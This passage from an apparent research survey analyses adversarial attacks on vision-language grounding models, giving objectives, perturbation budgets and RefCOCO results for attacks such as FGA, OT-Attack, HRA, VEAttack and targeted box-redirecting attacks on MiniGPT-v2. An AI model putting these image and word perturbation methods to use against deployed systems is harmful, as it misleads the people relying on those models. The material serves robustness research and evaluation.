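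When the user chooses the words, the image-only results for VLAttack are the better guide. For OFA on RefCOCO, the figure is 40.82% instead of 56.62%, while for UniTAB the difference is small. Even the image-only attack requires some knowledge of the text, because BSA uses the expression to compute the combined encoder's features. Uncertainty about the text also causes problems when attackers move an image to another model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied models that match images with captions, and in the supplement to *Set-level Guidance Attack* they attribute half of the failed transfers to images having several matching captions. The bidirectional attack addresses this uncertainty. The owner of a photograph could also use the attack to alter the picture before publishing, so that a segmentation model cannot pick out the people in it on request.

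Later papers have extended joint attacks. *HQA-VLAttack* criticises VLAttack's iterative cross-search for needing many queries. CMI-Attack, from *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* (2024), strengthens the interaction between the image and text changes and is tested on the caption datasets Flickr30K and MSCOCO. OT-Attack and HRA are designed to transfer between models. *See No Evil* attacks trackers that follow an object through a video from a description in words. None of these papers repeats the VLAttack test on a 2026 MLLM, so VLAttack's figures still cover only two models from 2022.

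### Whether the changed text still describes the object

A change to the text is a valid attack only if the new expression still refers to the same object. Suppose an image shows one man in a red cap and another in a blue cap, and the attack changes "the man in the red cap" to "the man in the blue cap". A model that then returns the second man is correct, but the scoring rule would record a successful attack because it still uses the original box.

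Zhang and colleagues guard against this by limiting the change to one token and asking BERT for substitutes that fit the context. Yin and colleagues add the similarity threshold of 0.95. Neither safeguard checks whether the altered expression still refers to the same object. A sentence encoder measures how close two sentences are in general meaning, but a referring expression often depends on one distinguishing word. A typical RefCOCO expression is so short that one replacement changes more than a quarter of it. In an example that Yin and colleagues use to explain the text step, the attack succeeds by replacing "small" with "cute". If a photograph shows two children, changing "the small kid" to "the cute kid" may make it unclear which child is meant.

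Their human study used 650 answers from ViLT, a model that answers questions about images, and included no grounding results. Workers saw the original image and question with the answer the model gave after the attack. They judged 287 of the answers (44%) definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct, whereas the automatically measured success rate of the attack was 78.05% for the same model and dataset. The workers never saw the altered wording, so they could not judge whether it had kept its meaning.

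The clicking game behind RefCOCO could serve as a suitable test. An attack would count only if a person shown the original image and the altered expression still clicked on the original object. Without such a check, the 12 to 19 points that the text changes added on OFA are an upper estimate of the harm done by wording that still identifies the right object.

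## Attacks prepared on another model or another task

A transfer attack uses an image prepared on a substitute model. In published tests of grounding, the substitute often performs a different task from the model under attack. Most transfer attacks on image-and-text models target retrieval, the task of finding the caption that fits an image, or the reverse. Their designers then check whether the same changes disturb localisation. Reported losses in accuracy range from about 1 to 26 points. The range reflects differences in the attacks' strength, in how each attacked model picks its box, and in how accurate that model was before the attack.

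### How ALBEF picks a box

ALBEF, the model attacked in most of these tests, uses a heatmap to rank boxes from a detector. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Zheng, Jiang and Deng, 2024) describes the procedure. The fusion encoder combines the photograph and the expression into a single vector $e$. A small classifier has two weight vectors, $\omega_0$ for "no match" and $\omega_1$ for "match", and the match score is the product $e \cdot \omega_1$. ALBEF then traces the gradient of this score back through the network to find which parts of the image support the match.

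Grad-CAM turns the result into a heatmap. A region is hot if the text attends to it and that attention raises the match score. ALBEF cuts a 384 × 384 pixel image into patches 16 pixels wide, so the heatmap has 24 × 24 cells. For "the man in the red cap", the heat should gather on the man and his cap. ALBEF compares the heat in the proposed boxes and chooses the one with the best score. The heatmap can therefore be quite inaccurate without changing the answer. If an attack moves the heat from the man's cap to his shoes, ALBEF still chooses the same box.

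ALBEF chooses among boxes proposed by a detector, so even a ruined heatmap does not reduce its accuracy to zero. If the detector proposes four boxes for the photograph (the two men, a car and a dog) and the heatmap no longer depends on the expression, ALBEF still returns the right man about one time in four. If the attack destroys only the evidence about the cap, ALBEF can still tell people from cars and dogs, and it is right about half the time. In general, when $k$ of $n$ proposals have an IoU above 0.5 with the correct box, a random choice succeeds with probability $k/n$. A model that writes its own coordinates can fall closer to zero, because a random rectangle seldom has an IoU above 0.5 with the correct box.

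Accuracy could fall below this chance level, and close to zero, if an attack moved the heat onto a wrong box every time. The attacks in this section instead separate the features of the attacked image from those of the text or the original image, and the heat moves as a side effect.

White-box results suggest that the cushion is large. Zheng and colleagues' main attack, the Feature Guidance Attack (FGA), uses ALBEF's own weights to push the combined vector away from $\omega_1$. A variant, FGA-T, first replaces one word of the expression. The table gives percentage accuracy on RefCOCO+ and, for comparison, on visual entailment, where the same type of model chooses among three answers. All the image attacks except the patch had a budget of 2/255.

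| Attack with ALBEF's weights | val | test A | test B | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.44 | 65.91 | 46.25 | 79.91 |
| One word only | 49.17 | 54.05 | 39.27 | 55.09 |
| Image only, by feature distance | 45.78 | 51.48 | 36.16 | 42.72 |
| Co-Attack | 36.61 | 39.87 | 30.21 | 19.36 |
| FGA (image only) | 36.54 | 42.18 | 29.33 | 5.66 |
| FGA-T (image and one word) | 34.11 | 38.16 | 28.86 | 2.78 |
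| FGA as a small patch | 55.92 | 64.23 | 45.26 | 5.23 |

FGA-T reduced ALBEF's accuracy to under 3% on entailment, below the third that guessing would give, but to 29% to 38% on grounding. The attack works directly against the correct answer in entailment, whereas in grounding it works against the match score, which affects the ranking of the boxes only indirectly. The difference between the tasks was sharper under the patch attack, which can change pixels freely but only within a randomly placed area covering 2% of the image. It severely reduced entailment accuracy but lowered grounding accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 points, perhaps because most of the heatmap outside the patch kept its shape.

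### OT-Attack

In *OT-Attack*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2023) prepared altered images on TCL and tested them on ALBEF. The attack only had to transfer between similar models. They share an architecture and differ mainly in their training objectives, so they are likely to have learned similar features.

OT-Attack builds on the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) of Lu, Wang and colleagues. An image altered against one view and one caption tends to rely on quirks of the substitute model. SGA therefore makes several rescaled copies of the image, gathers several captions for it, and seeks one change that lowers the average similarity between copies and captions. Han and colleagues found that SGA's success against TCL, with ALBEF as the substitute, rose at first and then fell as they added copies, although more copies should make the change more general.

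They blame the averaging. A copy that enlarges one corner of a photograph fits a caption about that corner and has little to do with the others, but SGA gives every pairing the same weight. OT-Attack replaces the average with optimal transport, a method originally devised for moving goods at the lowest cost. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between copy $i$ and caption $j$, and let $C_{ij} = 1 - S_{ij}$ be the cost of pairing them. The method looks for weights $T_{ij} \ge 0$ that minimise

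$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, C_{ij},$$

subject to the condition that the weights for each copy, and those for each caption, add up to a fixed share.

In a hypothetical example, the photograph of the two men has two copies, one enlarged around the red cap and one showing the whole scene, and two captions, "a man in a red cap" and "two men on a street". The enlarged copy has a similarity of 0.9 with the first caption and 0.3 with the second, while the full view has 0.4 and 0.8. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. If each copy and each caption must carry half of the weight, the plan with the smallest weighted distance pairs the enlarged copy with the first caption and the full view with the second. That distance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

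The attack then changes the image to raise this minimum cost, recomputing the plan at every step. If the attack separated only the enlarged copy from the caption about the cap, the plan could shift weight to another pairing, so the attack has to raise the cost of every low-cost pairing. OT-Attack uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds an approximate plan quickly by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix in turn. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. With equal shares and a very large $\lambda$, all pairings get the same weight and the loss becomes SGA's average.

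Han and colleagues used six sizes, from half to double the original, flipped the copies horizontally, and took up to five captions per image. The budget was 2/255, over ten steps. On retrieval from Flickr30K, the attack prepared on TCL succeeded against ALBEF for 57.32% of the searches for a caption, compared with 48.91% for SGA. On grounding, the effect almost disappeared:

| ALBEF on RefCOCO+ | val | test A | test B |
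|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.4 | 65.9 | 46.2 |
| SGA, prepared on TCL | 56.5 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| OT-Attack, prepared on TCL | 56.3 | 63.5 | 45.0 |

OT-Attack lowered ALBEF's accuracy by 2.1 points on val, 2.4 on test A and 1.2 on test B, or between 3% and 4% of its clean accuracy. Its lead over SGA is about 22 expressions out of 10,758 on val, 11 out of 5,726 on test A and 20 out of 4,889 on test B. These differences are too small to show that optimal transport helps in attacks on grounding, though its advantage on retrieval is clear.

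Retrieval is easier to disrupt than grounding because the correct answer has more competitors. In the Flickr30K test, ALBEF has to rank a correct caption above thousands of wrong ones, and a small shift in the features may put a wrong one first. In grounding, the correct box competes with only a few others, and the heatmap has to move almost completely off it before another box wins. The retrieval attack also changed the captions, whereas Han and colleagues do not specify whether they altered the referring expressions. The small losses suggest that they did not, since replacing one word lowered ALBEF's score by 7 to 12 points in the white-box tests of Zheng and colleagues, without any change to the image, and word changes tend to transfer well between these two models.

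### One perturbation for every image

OT-Attack computes a new perturbation for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker learns once and can add to any image, including new ones. In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) used their method, HRA, to learn such a pattern from the photographs and captions of Flickr30K, then applied it unchanged to RefCOCO+.

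Let $x_i$ be a training image, $y_i$ its caption, $f_I$ and $f_T$ the substitute's image and text encoders, and $\ell$ a measure of how much two outputs differ. HRA looks for one pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell\big(f_I(x_i+\delta),\, f_I(x_i)\big) + \ell\big(f_I(x_i+\delta),\, f_T(y_i)\big) \Big), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The first term moves each altered image away from its original in feature space, and the second moves it away from its caption. The pattern starts as random noise. For each batch of 16 images, HRA adds the same pattern to every image, averages the gradients, and uses the average for one PGD step on the pattern. Changes that work for only one image tend to cancel out in the average, while those that work for many accumulate. The resulting pattern is usually weaker than a perturbation made for one image, which is one reason shared-pattern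 attacks use larger budgets. HRA's budget is 12/255, six times OT-Attack's.

A pattern can still fit the substitute model too closely. To counter this, HRA combines three gradients at each update: the current one, the previous one with a weight of 0.9, and an estimate of the gradient a few steps ahead with a weight of 0.1. The paper's equation adds the last term, but its algorithm subtracts it, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check the sign. Training with a two-step lookahead took 553 seconds on a single graphics processor. After that, the attacker only has to resize the pattern to the victim's input format.

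HRA also replaces one word of the expression. It masks each word in the training captions in turn, measures how much the sentence's features change, and keeps the most influential words. It then inserts these words into other sentences and selects the ones that change the features most as trigger words. At test time, one variant replaces a random word with a trigger word, and the other replaces the most important word.

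The next table gives ALBEF's accuracy on RefCOCO+ under perturbations learned on ALBEF or on CLIP. The victim is a version of ALBEF built for grounding, so even the ALBEF columns involve a change of task. ETU and FD-UAP are earlier universal attacks that change only the image, while C-PGC changes both the image and the text.

| Attack | ALBEF: val | test A | test B | CLIP: val | test A | test B |
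|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.24 | 56.71 | 44.79 | 51.24 | 56.71 | 44.79 |
| ETU (image) | 45.49 | 49.70 | 38.00 | 48.50 | 51.54 | 41.66 |
| FD-UAP (image) | 46.08 | 51.36 | 36.53 | 49.09 | 52.74 | 42.28 |
| C-PGC (image and text) | 39.22 | 42.82 | 33.83 | 41.59 | 44.22 | 36.74 |
| HRA, random word | 32.60 | 32.80 | 28.00 | 34.21 | 34.93 | 31.85 |
| HRA, most important word | 31.58 | 32.01 | 28.37 | 32.85 | 33.86 | 31.74 |

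With ALBEF as the substitute, HRA reduced the victim's accuracy to about 32% on val and test A and 28% on test B. HRA lowered accuracy by 16 to 25 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the best image-only attack in the table. Much of this advantage probably comes from the replaced word. Zhang, Bai and Huang did not test the word replacement and the image perturbation separately for grounding, but they did for retrieval, with CLIP as the substitute and ALBEF as the victim. When ALBEF retrieved images from captions, the full attack succeeded 70.28% of the time, the word replacement alone 57.95% and the image perturbation alone 21.23%. When it retrieved captions from images, the word replacement and the image perturbation were about equally strong, at 22.73% and 20.33%, and the full attack reached 40.98%.

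Replacing a word also makes the loss of accuracy hard to interpret, because the new expression may no longer identify the object. Co-Attack and VLAttack at least use a language model to choose words that fit the context, but HRA inserts the same few trigger words everywhere and limits only their number. Part of the fall from 51% to 32% is therefore probably due to lost information. The paper does not report human accuracy on the altered expressions, so the size of this part is unknown.

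Which word was replaced mattered little in grounding. Replacing the most important word instead of a random one lowered accuracy by another 1.02 points on val and 0.79 on test A, and raised it by 0.37 on test B. In the retrieval test just described, it raised the success rate from 57.65% to 70.28%. One possible explanation is that the expressions are short, so a random replacement often hits the decisive word anyway. ALBEF may also have already been close to its chance level. HRA's 28% on test B is almost the same as the 28.86% that Zheng and colleagues reached with full access to the weights and a much smaller pixel budget.

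### Disturbing only the vision encoder

Many systems use the same few vision encoders, most commonly CLIP's. An attacker who knows a system's encoder can attack the system without knowing its other components, the task or the text. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, developed such an attack for MLLMs and then tried it on grounding.

CLIP's encoder divides an image into patches and produces one vector for each, called a patch token, and a further vector, the class token, that summarises the whole image. VEAttack runs PGD to make the patch tokens point in a different direction from the originals:

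$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\cos\big(f_V(x+\delta),\, f_V(x)\big),$$

where $f_V$ returns the patch tokens. An earlier method, AttackVLM-ii, does the same with the class token. Mei and colleagues prefer the patch tokens because these are what most MLLMs pass on to the language model. They derive a bound according to which a change aimed at the class token reaches the patch tokens with at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ of its strength, where $n$ is the number of patches. For 256 patches this is 0.19. The derivation assumes nearly uniform attention and a weight matrix with a norm close to 1. With the norm of 1.23 that they measured, the same formula gives 0.25, which still supports the argument.

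The grounding test used ReCLIP as the victim model, a 2022 system that uses CLIP to choose among proposed boxes without training on referring expressions. The attack ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| ReCLIP's accuracy | RefCOCO val | test A | test B | RefCOCO+ val | test A | test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 48.2 | 49.0 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 49.1 |
| VT-Attack | 34.5 | 35.4 | 40.7 | 35.7 | 34.7 | 37.9 |
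| AttackVLM-ii | 28.9 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| VEAttack | 27.1 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 27.4 | 24.6 | 29.6 |

VEAttack lowered accuracy by 20 to 26 percentage points without using the expression or the correct box. On RefCOCO val, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 27.1%, a relative loss of 44%. This is roughly ten times the effect of OT-Attack at the same pixel budget, but the attacker was in a much better position. ReCLIP adds no trained weights to CLIP's, so an attacker with the encoder has most of what determines the ranking. The attack therefore had to transfer to a new task but hardly to a new model.

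Attacking patch tokens also gave a much smaller advantage than it did on MLLMs. When the MLLM LLaVA-1.5 (7B) described images at the same budget, AttackVLM-ii lowered its caption score from 115.5 to 40.9, and VEAttack to 10.8. On ReCLIP, VEAttack is stronger by 1.4 to 4.5 points on five splits, but AttackVLM-ii is stronger by 1.7 points on RefCOCO+ test B. A likely reason is that CLIP compares images with text through the class token, which AttackVLM-ii attacks directly. Sampling error may also matter. In their main experiments, Mei and colleagues attacked 500 random images and scored clean accuracy on all samples. If they did the same here, with one expression per image, an accuracy of 27% would have a standard error of 2 points.

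How well such an attack carries over to a different encoder depends strongly on the substitute model it was prepared on. Mei and colleagues compared the ordinary CLIP encoder with FARE, a version trained further on attacked images to make it more robust. In retrieval, images prepared on CLIP defeated ALBEF in 16.58% of searches for a caption, and images prepared on FARE did so in 35.35%. Mei and colleagues explain that superficial changes are enough to fool the ordinary encoder, whereas an attack on a robust one has to distort features that other models also rely on. Publicly releasing a robust encoder can therefore also help attackers.

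Encoders adapted to one MLLM were poor surrogates for attacking others. At 16/255, images prepared on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder cut that model's own caption score to 9.1 but left LLaVA-1.5 at 114.5, almost its clean score. Neither comparison tested grounding. OT-Attack's success in retrieval carried over only weakly to ALBEF's boxes, so a higher transfer rate in retrieval does not by itself predict a large loss of localisation accuracy.

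### Unequal baselines

The papers report different accuracies for ALBEF before any attack. Zheng and colleagues give 58.44% on RefCOCO+ val, 65.91% on test A and 46.25% on test B, and Han and colleagues give the same figures to within rounding. Zhang, Bai and Huang give 51.24%, 56.71% and 44.79%, which are 7.2, 9.2 and 1.5 points lower, and do not explain the difference. They may have used different trained weights, different detector proposals or a different layer for the heatmap. The gap is larger for people (test A) than for other objects (test B), but this does not identify the cause.

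Mixing baselines from different papers gives misleading results. OT-Attack left ALBEF with 56.3% on val, which is 5 points above the clean accuracy in the HRA paper, so comparing the two would suggest that the attack improved the model. HRA's 31.58% on val is a loss of 19.7 points from its own baseline but would be a loss of 26.9 points from the baseline of Zheng and colleagues. On test A, the loss would be 33.9 points instead of 24.7.

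The row labelled SGA in the HRA paper refers to a different attack from the set-level SGA that OT-Attack extends. The HRA paper's SGA learns a universal perturbation by pooling gradients from many small batches.

The next table gives losses on RefCOCO+ in percentage points and, in brackets, as a share of clean accuracy. Each loss is measured against the clean score from the same paper.

| Attack | Substitute and victim | Budget | val | test A | test B |
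|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT-Attack | TCL, ALBEF | 2/255 | 2.1 (4%) | 2.4 (4%) | 1.2 (3%) |
| HRA, most important word | CLIP, ALBEF | 12/255, one word | 18.4 (36%) | 22.9 (40%) | 13.1 (29%) |
| HRA, most important word | ALBEF, ALBEF for grounding | 12/255, one word | 19.7 (38%) | 24.7 (44%) | 16.4 (37%) |
| VEAttack | CLIP's encoder, ReCLIP | 2/255 | 19.9 (42%) | 26.2 (52%) | 19.5 (40%) |
| FGA-T | none (white-box), ALBEF | 2/255, one word | 24.3 (42%) | 27.8 (42%) | 17.4 (38%) |

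HRA leaves lower accuracy than the white-box attack FGA-T on every split, but it also takes away fewer points on every split. Its relative loss is smaller than FGA-T's on val and test B and larger on test A. Because the clean scores and budgets differ, none of these comparisons shows which attack is better.

Zhang, Yi and Sang reported success rates of 9.8%, 10.8% and 6.8% on val, test A and test B for a one-word change against ALBEF, but did not define success rate. In the same kind of test, Zheng and colleagues measured losses of 9.3, 11.9 and 7.0 points, which are 16%, 18% and 15% of clean accuracy. The older success rates are much closer to the losses in points, so they are probably also losses in points.

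In all five rows, accuracy fell by more points on people than on other objects. With MiniGPT-v2, which generates coordinates itself, it fell slightly more on other objects. The detector may explain part of this difference. When it proposes no good box for an object, the ranking system gets the expression wrong with or without an attack, and in the early system of Yu and colleagues, imperfect detection reduced accuracy far more on other objects than on people. Higher accuracy on people before the attack, which leaves more to lose, cannot fully explain the larger loss, because on RefCOCO ReCLIP was more accurate on other objects before the attack and still lost more on people.

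The relative losses are also hard to interpret without knowing how often a random choice among the proposals would be right. If it were right 25% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, ALBEF's 51.24% accuracy on val would be 26.24 points above chance. HRA's 19.66-point reduction would then be 75% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 38% of the total accuracy. None of the four papers reports the accuracy of a random choice. Researchers could measure it with little computation by scoring the same boxes with the expressions shuffled between images.

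## A white-box attack on a multimodal language model

Gao and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2, an MLLM that writes its own coordinates, and used its weights to compute every change to the image. In most of the transfer tests, by contrast, the attacker prepared the image on another model, and the victim chose among boxes that a detector had proposed. Gao and colleagues left the expression unchanged and took 100 PGD steps of 1/255 within a budget of 16/255. The stronger of their two untargeted attacks cut average accuracy over the eight splits from 81.15% to 23.24%.

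### Attacking the embedding or the coordinate text

One untargeted attack disturbs the image embedding from MiniGPT-v2's vision encoder. The other is aimed at the box coordinates, which the language model generates one token at a time.

The image embedding attack looks for the change $\delta$ that moves the embedding as far as possible from the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2^2.$$

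Here $x$ is the original image and $f$ is the vision encoder. The squared distance is the sum of the squared changes in the embedding's numbers. The formula doesn't include the expression or the correct box, so one altered photograph can be used for every question about it. The attacker doesn't have to run the language model. Before the first step, the two embeddings are identical and the gradient is zero, so PGD has to start from a slightly randomised image.

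The textual bounding box attack lowers the probability that the model writes the correct coordinates:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p\big(b^j \mid b^{<j},\, x+\delta,\, t\big).$$

The correct box, written as text, consists of $L$ tokens $b^1, \dots, b^L$. The term $p(b^j \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $j$ given the preceding tokens, the altered image and the expression $t$. If the box takes four tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the attack lowers each token's probability to 0.3, the probability of the whole text falls below 1%.

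The attacker wants to lower the IoU, but PGD cannot do this directly when the model outputs the box as text. The model chooses the most probable token at each position, and a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes that choice. The gradient of the IoU is therefore zero almost everywhere. Token probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker uses PGD to change them instead.

### Losses on the eight splits

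The next table gives MiniGPT-v2's Acc@0.5 in per cent. Each loss is in percentage points, with the share of clean accuracy in brackets.

| Split | Clean | Embedding attack | Loss | Text attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO val | 84.96 | 29.58 | 55.4 (65%) | 43.60 | 41.4 (49%) |
| RefCOCO test A | 89.39 | 35.60 | 53.8 (60%) | 49.60 | 39.8 (45%) |
| RefCOCO test B | 82.15 | 19.23 | 62.9 (77%) | 36.58 | 45.6 (55%) |
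| RefCOCO+ val | 76.22 | 21.86 | 54.4 (71%) | 36.18 | 40.0 (53%) |
| RefCOCO+ test A | 82.57 | 27.78 | 54.8 (66%) | 42.42 | 40.2 (49%) |
| RefCOCO+ test B | 70.30 | 12.64 | 57.7 (82%) | 28.65 | 41.7 (59%) |
| RefCOCOg val | 81.61 | 19.28 | 62.3 (76%) | 36.74 | 44.9 (55%) |
| RefCOCOg test | 82.01 | 19.91 | 62.1 (76%) | 37.41 | 44.6 (54%) |

The embedding attack was stronger on every split, by 14 to 17.5 points. Gao and colleagues write that the coordinate-text attack left an average of 33.90%, but their eight values average 38.90%, so the printed mean probably contains a wrong digit. The average gap between the two attacks is 15.7 points, not 10.7.

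Both attacks did more damage on test B, which covers objects other than people, than on test A, which covers people. Under the embedding attack on RefCOCO, MiniGPT-v2 kept 40% of its clean accuracy on people and 23% on other objects. The gap was similar on RefCOCO+.

Measured in points, the difference between the losses on test A and test B is less certain. If the three or so expressions for each object always succeed or fail together, the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points. On RefCOCO, test B lost 9.1 points more than test A, which is more than five standard errors. On RefCOCO+, it lost only 2.9 points more, which could be chance.

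### Possible reasons for the larger loss on test B

Lower clean accuracy on test B cannot fully explain why the attack did more damage there, although a model that is already less confident in its answers may be easier to disrupt. MiniGPT-v2 had almost the same clean accuracy on RefCOCO+ test A (82.57%), which contains people, as on RefCOCO test B (82.15%). After the embedding attack, it scored 27.78% on the first and 19.23% on the second, a gap of about 8.5 points.

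Location words might also explain why accuracy held up better for people than for other objects, but the evidence is mixed. "Man on left" hints at where the box is even if the image features have become useless, and such hints might help more with people than with other objects. RefCOCO+ forbids these words, and the extra loss on test B is 2.9 points there, compared with 9.1 on RefCOCO. However, the share of accuracy that survived was 1.7 times as large for people as for other objects on RefCOCO and 1.9 times as large on RefCOCO+, which does not support the explanation.

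The size of the objects may matter too. If an attack shifts a box 20 pixels to the right, a box 200 pixels wide still has an IoU of 0.82 with its original, while a box 50 pixels wide has an IoU of only 0.43 and counts as wrong. If the objects in test B are smaller on average, the same shift will reduce accuracy more there. This explanation would also fit the opposite pattern that Mei and colleagues found with ReCLIP, which lost more accuracy on people. A detector draws ReCLIP's boxes, so an attack can make ReCLIP choose the wrong box but cannot shift the right one. This does not prove that object size matters, and Gao and colleagues do not give results by object size.

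MiniGPT-v2 may also have a default answer. When the embedding carries little information, the language model still has to output four plausible coordinates, and a tall box near the middle of the frame would match a photographed person more often than it would match a bowl or a bus. Part of the 35.60% on RefCOCO test A would then not depend on the image. Pairing each expression with an unrelated photograph and scoring the resulting boxes would measure that part.

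The model lost as large a share of its accuracy on RefCOCOg as on RefCOCO test B, even though RefCOCOg includes people as well as other objects. This is hard to explain by object type alone. RefCOCOg's expressions are more than twice as long as RefCOCO's, and a longer description may depend on more visual details that the attack can destroy.

### Sending every query to one corner

The targeted attacks raise the probability of a wrong box that the attacker has chosen. If $b^*$ is that box, written as text, the objective is

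$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p\big(b^{*j} \mid b^{*<j},\, x+\delta,\, t\big).$$

In what Gao and colleagues call the exclusive attack, $b^*$ is always the same box in the top left corner, covering 4% of the image. In a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, this box could be 128 pixels wide and 96 high. The attack aims to make the model return this box whether the user asks for the man in the red cap or for the dog.

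On unaltered images, MiniGPT-v2 hit the corner box in 0.13% of cases on average. This rate is low because a hit requires a predicted box that covers between 2% and 8% of the image and lies mostly in that corner. Under attack, the rate rose to 61.84%, with little variation between splits, from 60.77% on RefCOCOg test to 63.94% on RefCOCO test A. Since the baseline is so close to zero, the attack accounts for nearly all of these hits.

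### Swapping the boxes of the objects in an image

The permuted attack gives each object the box of the next one. With $N$ objects in an image, the target for expression $i$ is

$$b^* = b_{(i+1) \bmod N},$$

counting the objects from 0 to $N-1$. If the objects are the two men and a dog, a query for the first man should return the second man, a query for the second should return the dog, and a query for the dog should return the first man. Such an answer could be harder to notice than a box in an empty corner, because it fits a real object.

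| Split | Target box hit, no attack | Target box hit, under attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO val | 5.69 | 27.87 | 22.2 |
| RefCOCO test A | 5.17 | 30.26 | 25.1 |
| RefCOCO test B | 7.43 | 29.37 | 21.9 |
| RefCOCO+ val | 10.65 | 29.91 | 19.3 |
| RefCOCO+ test A | 7.87 | 30.66 | 22.8 |
| RefCOCO+ test B | 14.10 | 33.22 | 19.1 |
| RefCOCOg val | 10.09 | 30.12 | 20.0 |
| RefCOCOg test | 10.15 | 29.69 | 19.5 |

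On average, the swap attack raised the rate from 8.89% to 30.14%, a gain of 21.2 points, compared with 61.7 for the corner box. The remaining 70% of answers may be correct boxes, boxes around a third object or boxes around nothing. Gao and colleagues do not report how many fall into each group, so the table does not show how much the attack lowered accuracy.

Without an attack, MiniGPT-v2 missed 29.7% of the correct boxes on RefCOCO+ test B and hit the next object's box in 14.1% of cases. If all those hits were also misses of the correct box, the model chose that object in nearly half of its errors. The same calculation gives 38% to 56% on the other splits. Many errors without an attack are therefore probably confusions between objects rather than badly drawn boxes.

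Part of the baseline could simply come from images with only one annotated object. For these images, the rule makes the target equal to the correct box, so a correct answer counts as a successful attack. They can account for at most about 12% of the expressions in RefCOCOg val, because at a clean accuracy near 82%, correct answers on a larger share would alone exceed the baseline of 10.09%. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem in its own targeted tests by aiming at the top left corner whenever an image contains a single object.

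Gao and colleagues suggest that swapping is harder because the corner target is larger and always in the same place, whereas the swapped targets vary. The fixed position is a plausible reason. The size is less convincing, as the corner target covers only 4% of the image, while the man in the red cap in the example photograph covers about 20%.

The targeted attacks are meant to mislead the model whatever the user asks and to rearrange all the boxes in an image, but both formulas contain only a single expression $t$. If the attacker prepares a new image for each expression, a 30% success rate for swaps does not show that any single image swaps two objects at once. In the segmentation attacks of Chen, Fu and colleagues, images prepared with one description usually failed on others, which gives reason to doubt that one image would work for several expressions here. A stricter test would be to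 prepare one image using some of the expressions and score it on the rest.

### Why the text attack did less harm

Attacking the embedding was more effective than attacking the coordinates, even though answers are scored on their coordinates. Gao and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack destroys the visual features on which grounding depends, while attacking the coordinates mainly disturbs how the model writes its answer.

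Yet both attacks change only pixels, which reach the language model only through the vision encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied perturbations computed through a whole MLLM, LLaVA, and concluded that these still do harm mainly through the visual features. Both attacks on MiniGPT-v2 also had the same budget, so the text attack could have found any image that the embedding attack found, and an ideal search for wrong boxes would have done at least as much damage. The text attack's 15.7-point shortfall suggests a poorly suited loss or an incomplete search, and is not evidence that the coordinate text is hard to attack.

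The corner attack supports this reading, since it produced more wrong boxes than the untargeted text attack on three of the eight splits, even though any wrong box counted as a success for the untargeted attack. On RefCOCO test A, the corner attack made MiniGPT-v2 return the corner box for 63.94% of the expressions. Hardly any of those answers can also be correct, so accuracy was at most about 36%, compared with 49.60% under the untargeted attack. The corner attack also lowered accuracy more on RefCOCO val (at most 38%, compared with 43.60%) and on RefCOCO+ test A (at most 37%, compared with 42.42%). The figures for the other five splits are not enough to tell which attack was stronger.

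The logarithm in the loss may be one cause. Lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 4.5 and changes what the model writes. Lowering it further, from 0.01 to 0.0001, reduces the loss by another 4.6 but does not change the output, because the model already writes a different token. PGD can therefore use its budget to keep lowering the probability of a token that is already wrong while the others stay correct. The loss also does not distinguish large errors from small ones. A wrong last digit makes the correct text improbable but hardly moves the edge of the box. Both weaknesses are smaller in the targeted loss, because it approaches its limit only when all the tokens of the chosen box are likely.

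A similar difference between the two kinds of attack appears in a newer model, Qwen3-VL. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered photographs so that the model would mistake one object for another, such as a dog for a cat. They counted an attack as successful only if the model, in answer to three separate questions, named the new object, confirmed its presence and denied that the old one was there. One method pushed each visual token towards the token at the same position in a real photograph of the new object. The other raised the probability of a chosen answer.

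As the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the first method's success rate rose from 38.2% to 72%. The second method's rate stayed near 24%, even though the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. The second method's only advantage was on the question used to prepare the image, and it did poorly on another question that required the model to say the old object was absent.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that they made a separate altered image for each expression, which would give the text attack its most favourable conditions. The attack's dependence on one question can explain its weakness on MiniGPT-v2 only if they instead scored the same altered image on several expressions.

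A better untargeted test would start the text attack from the image the embedding attack produced, and would stop rewarding changes to tokens the model no longer writes. It would also count the model as failing on an expression if any attack made the box wrong. Until someone runs such a test, 23.24% is only an upper bound on the accuracy MiniGPT-v2 would keep under the strongest attack at this budget.

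### One model, one budget and no defence

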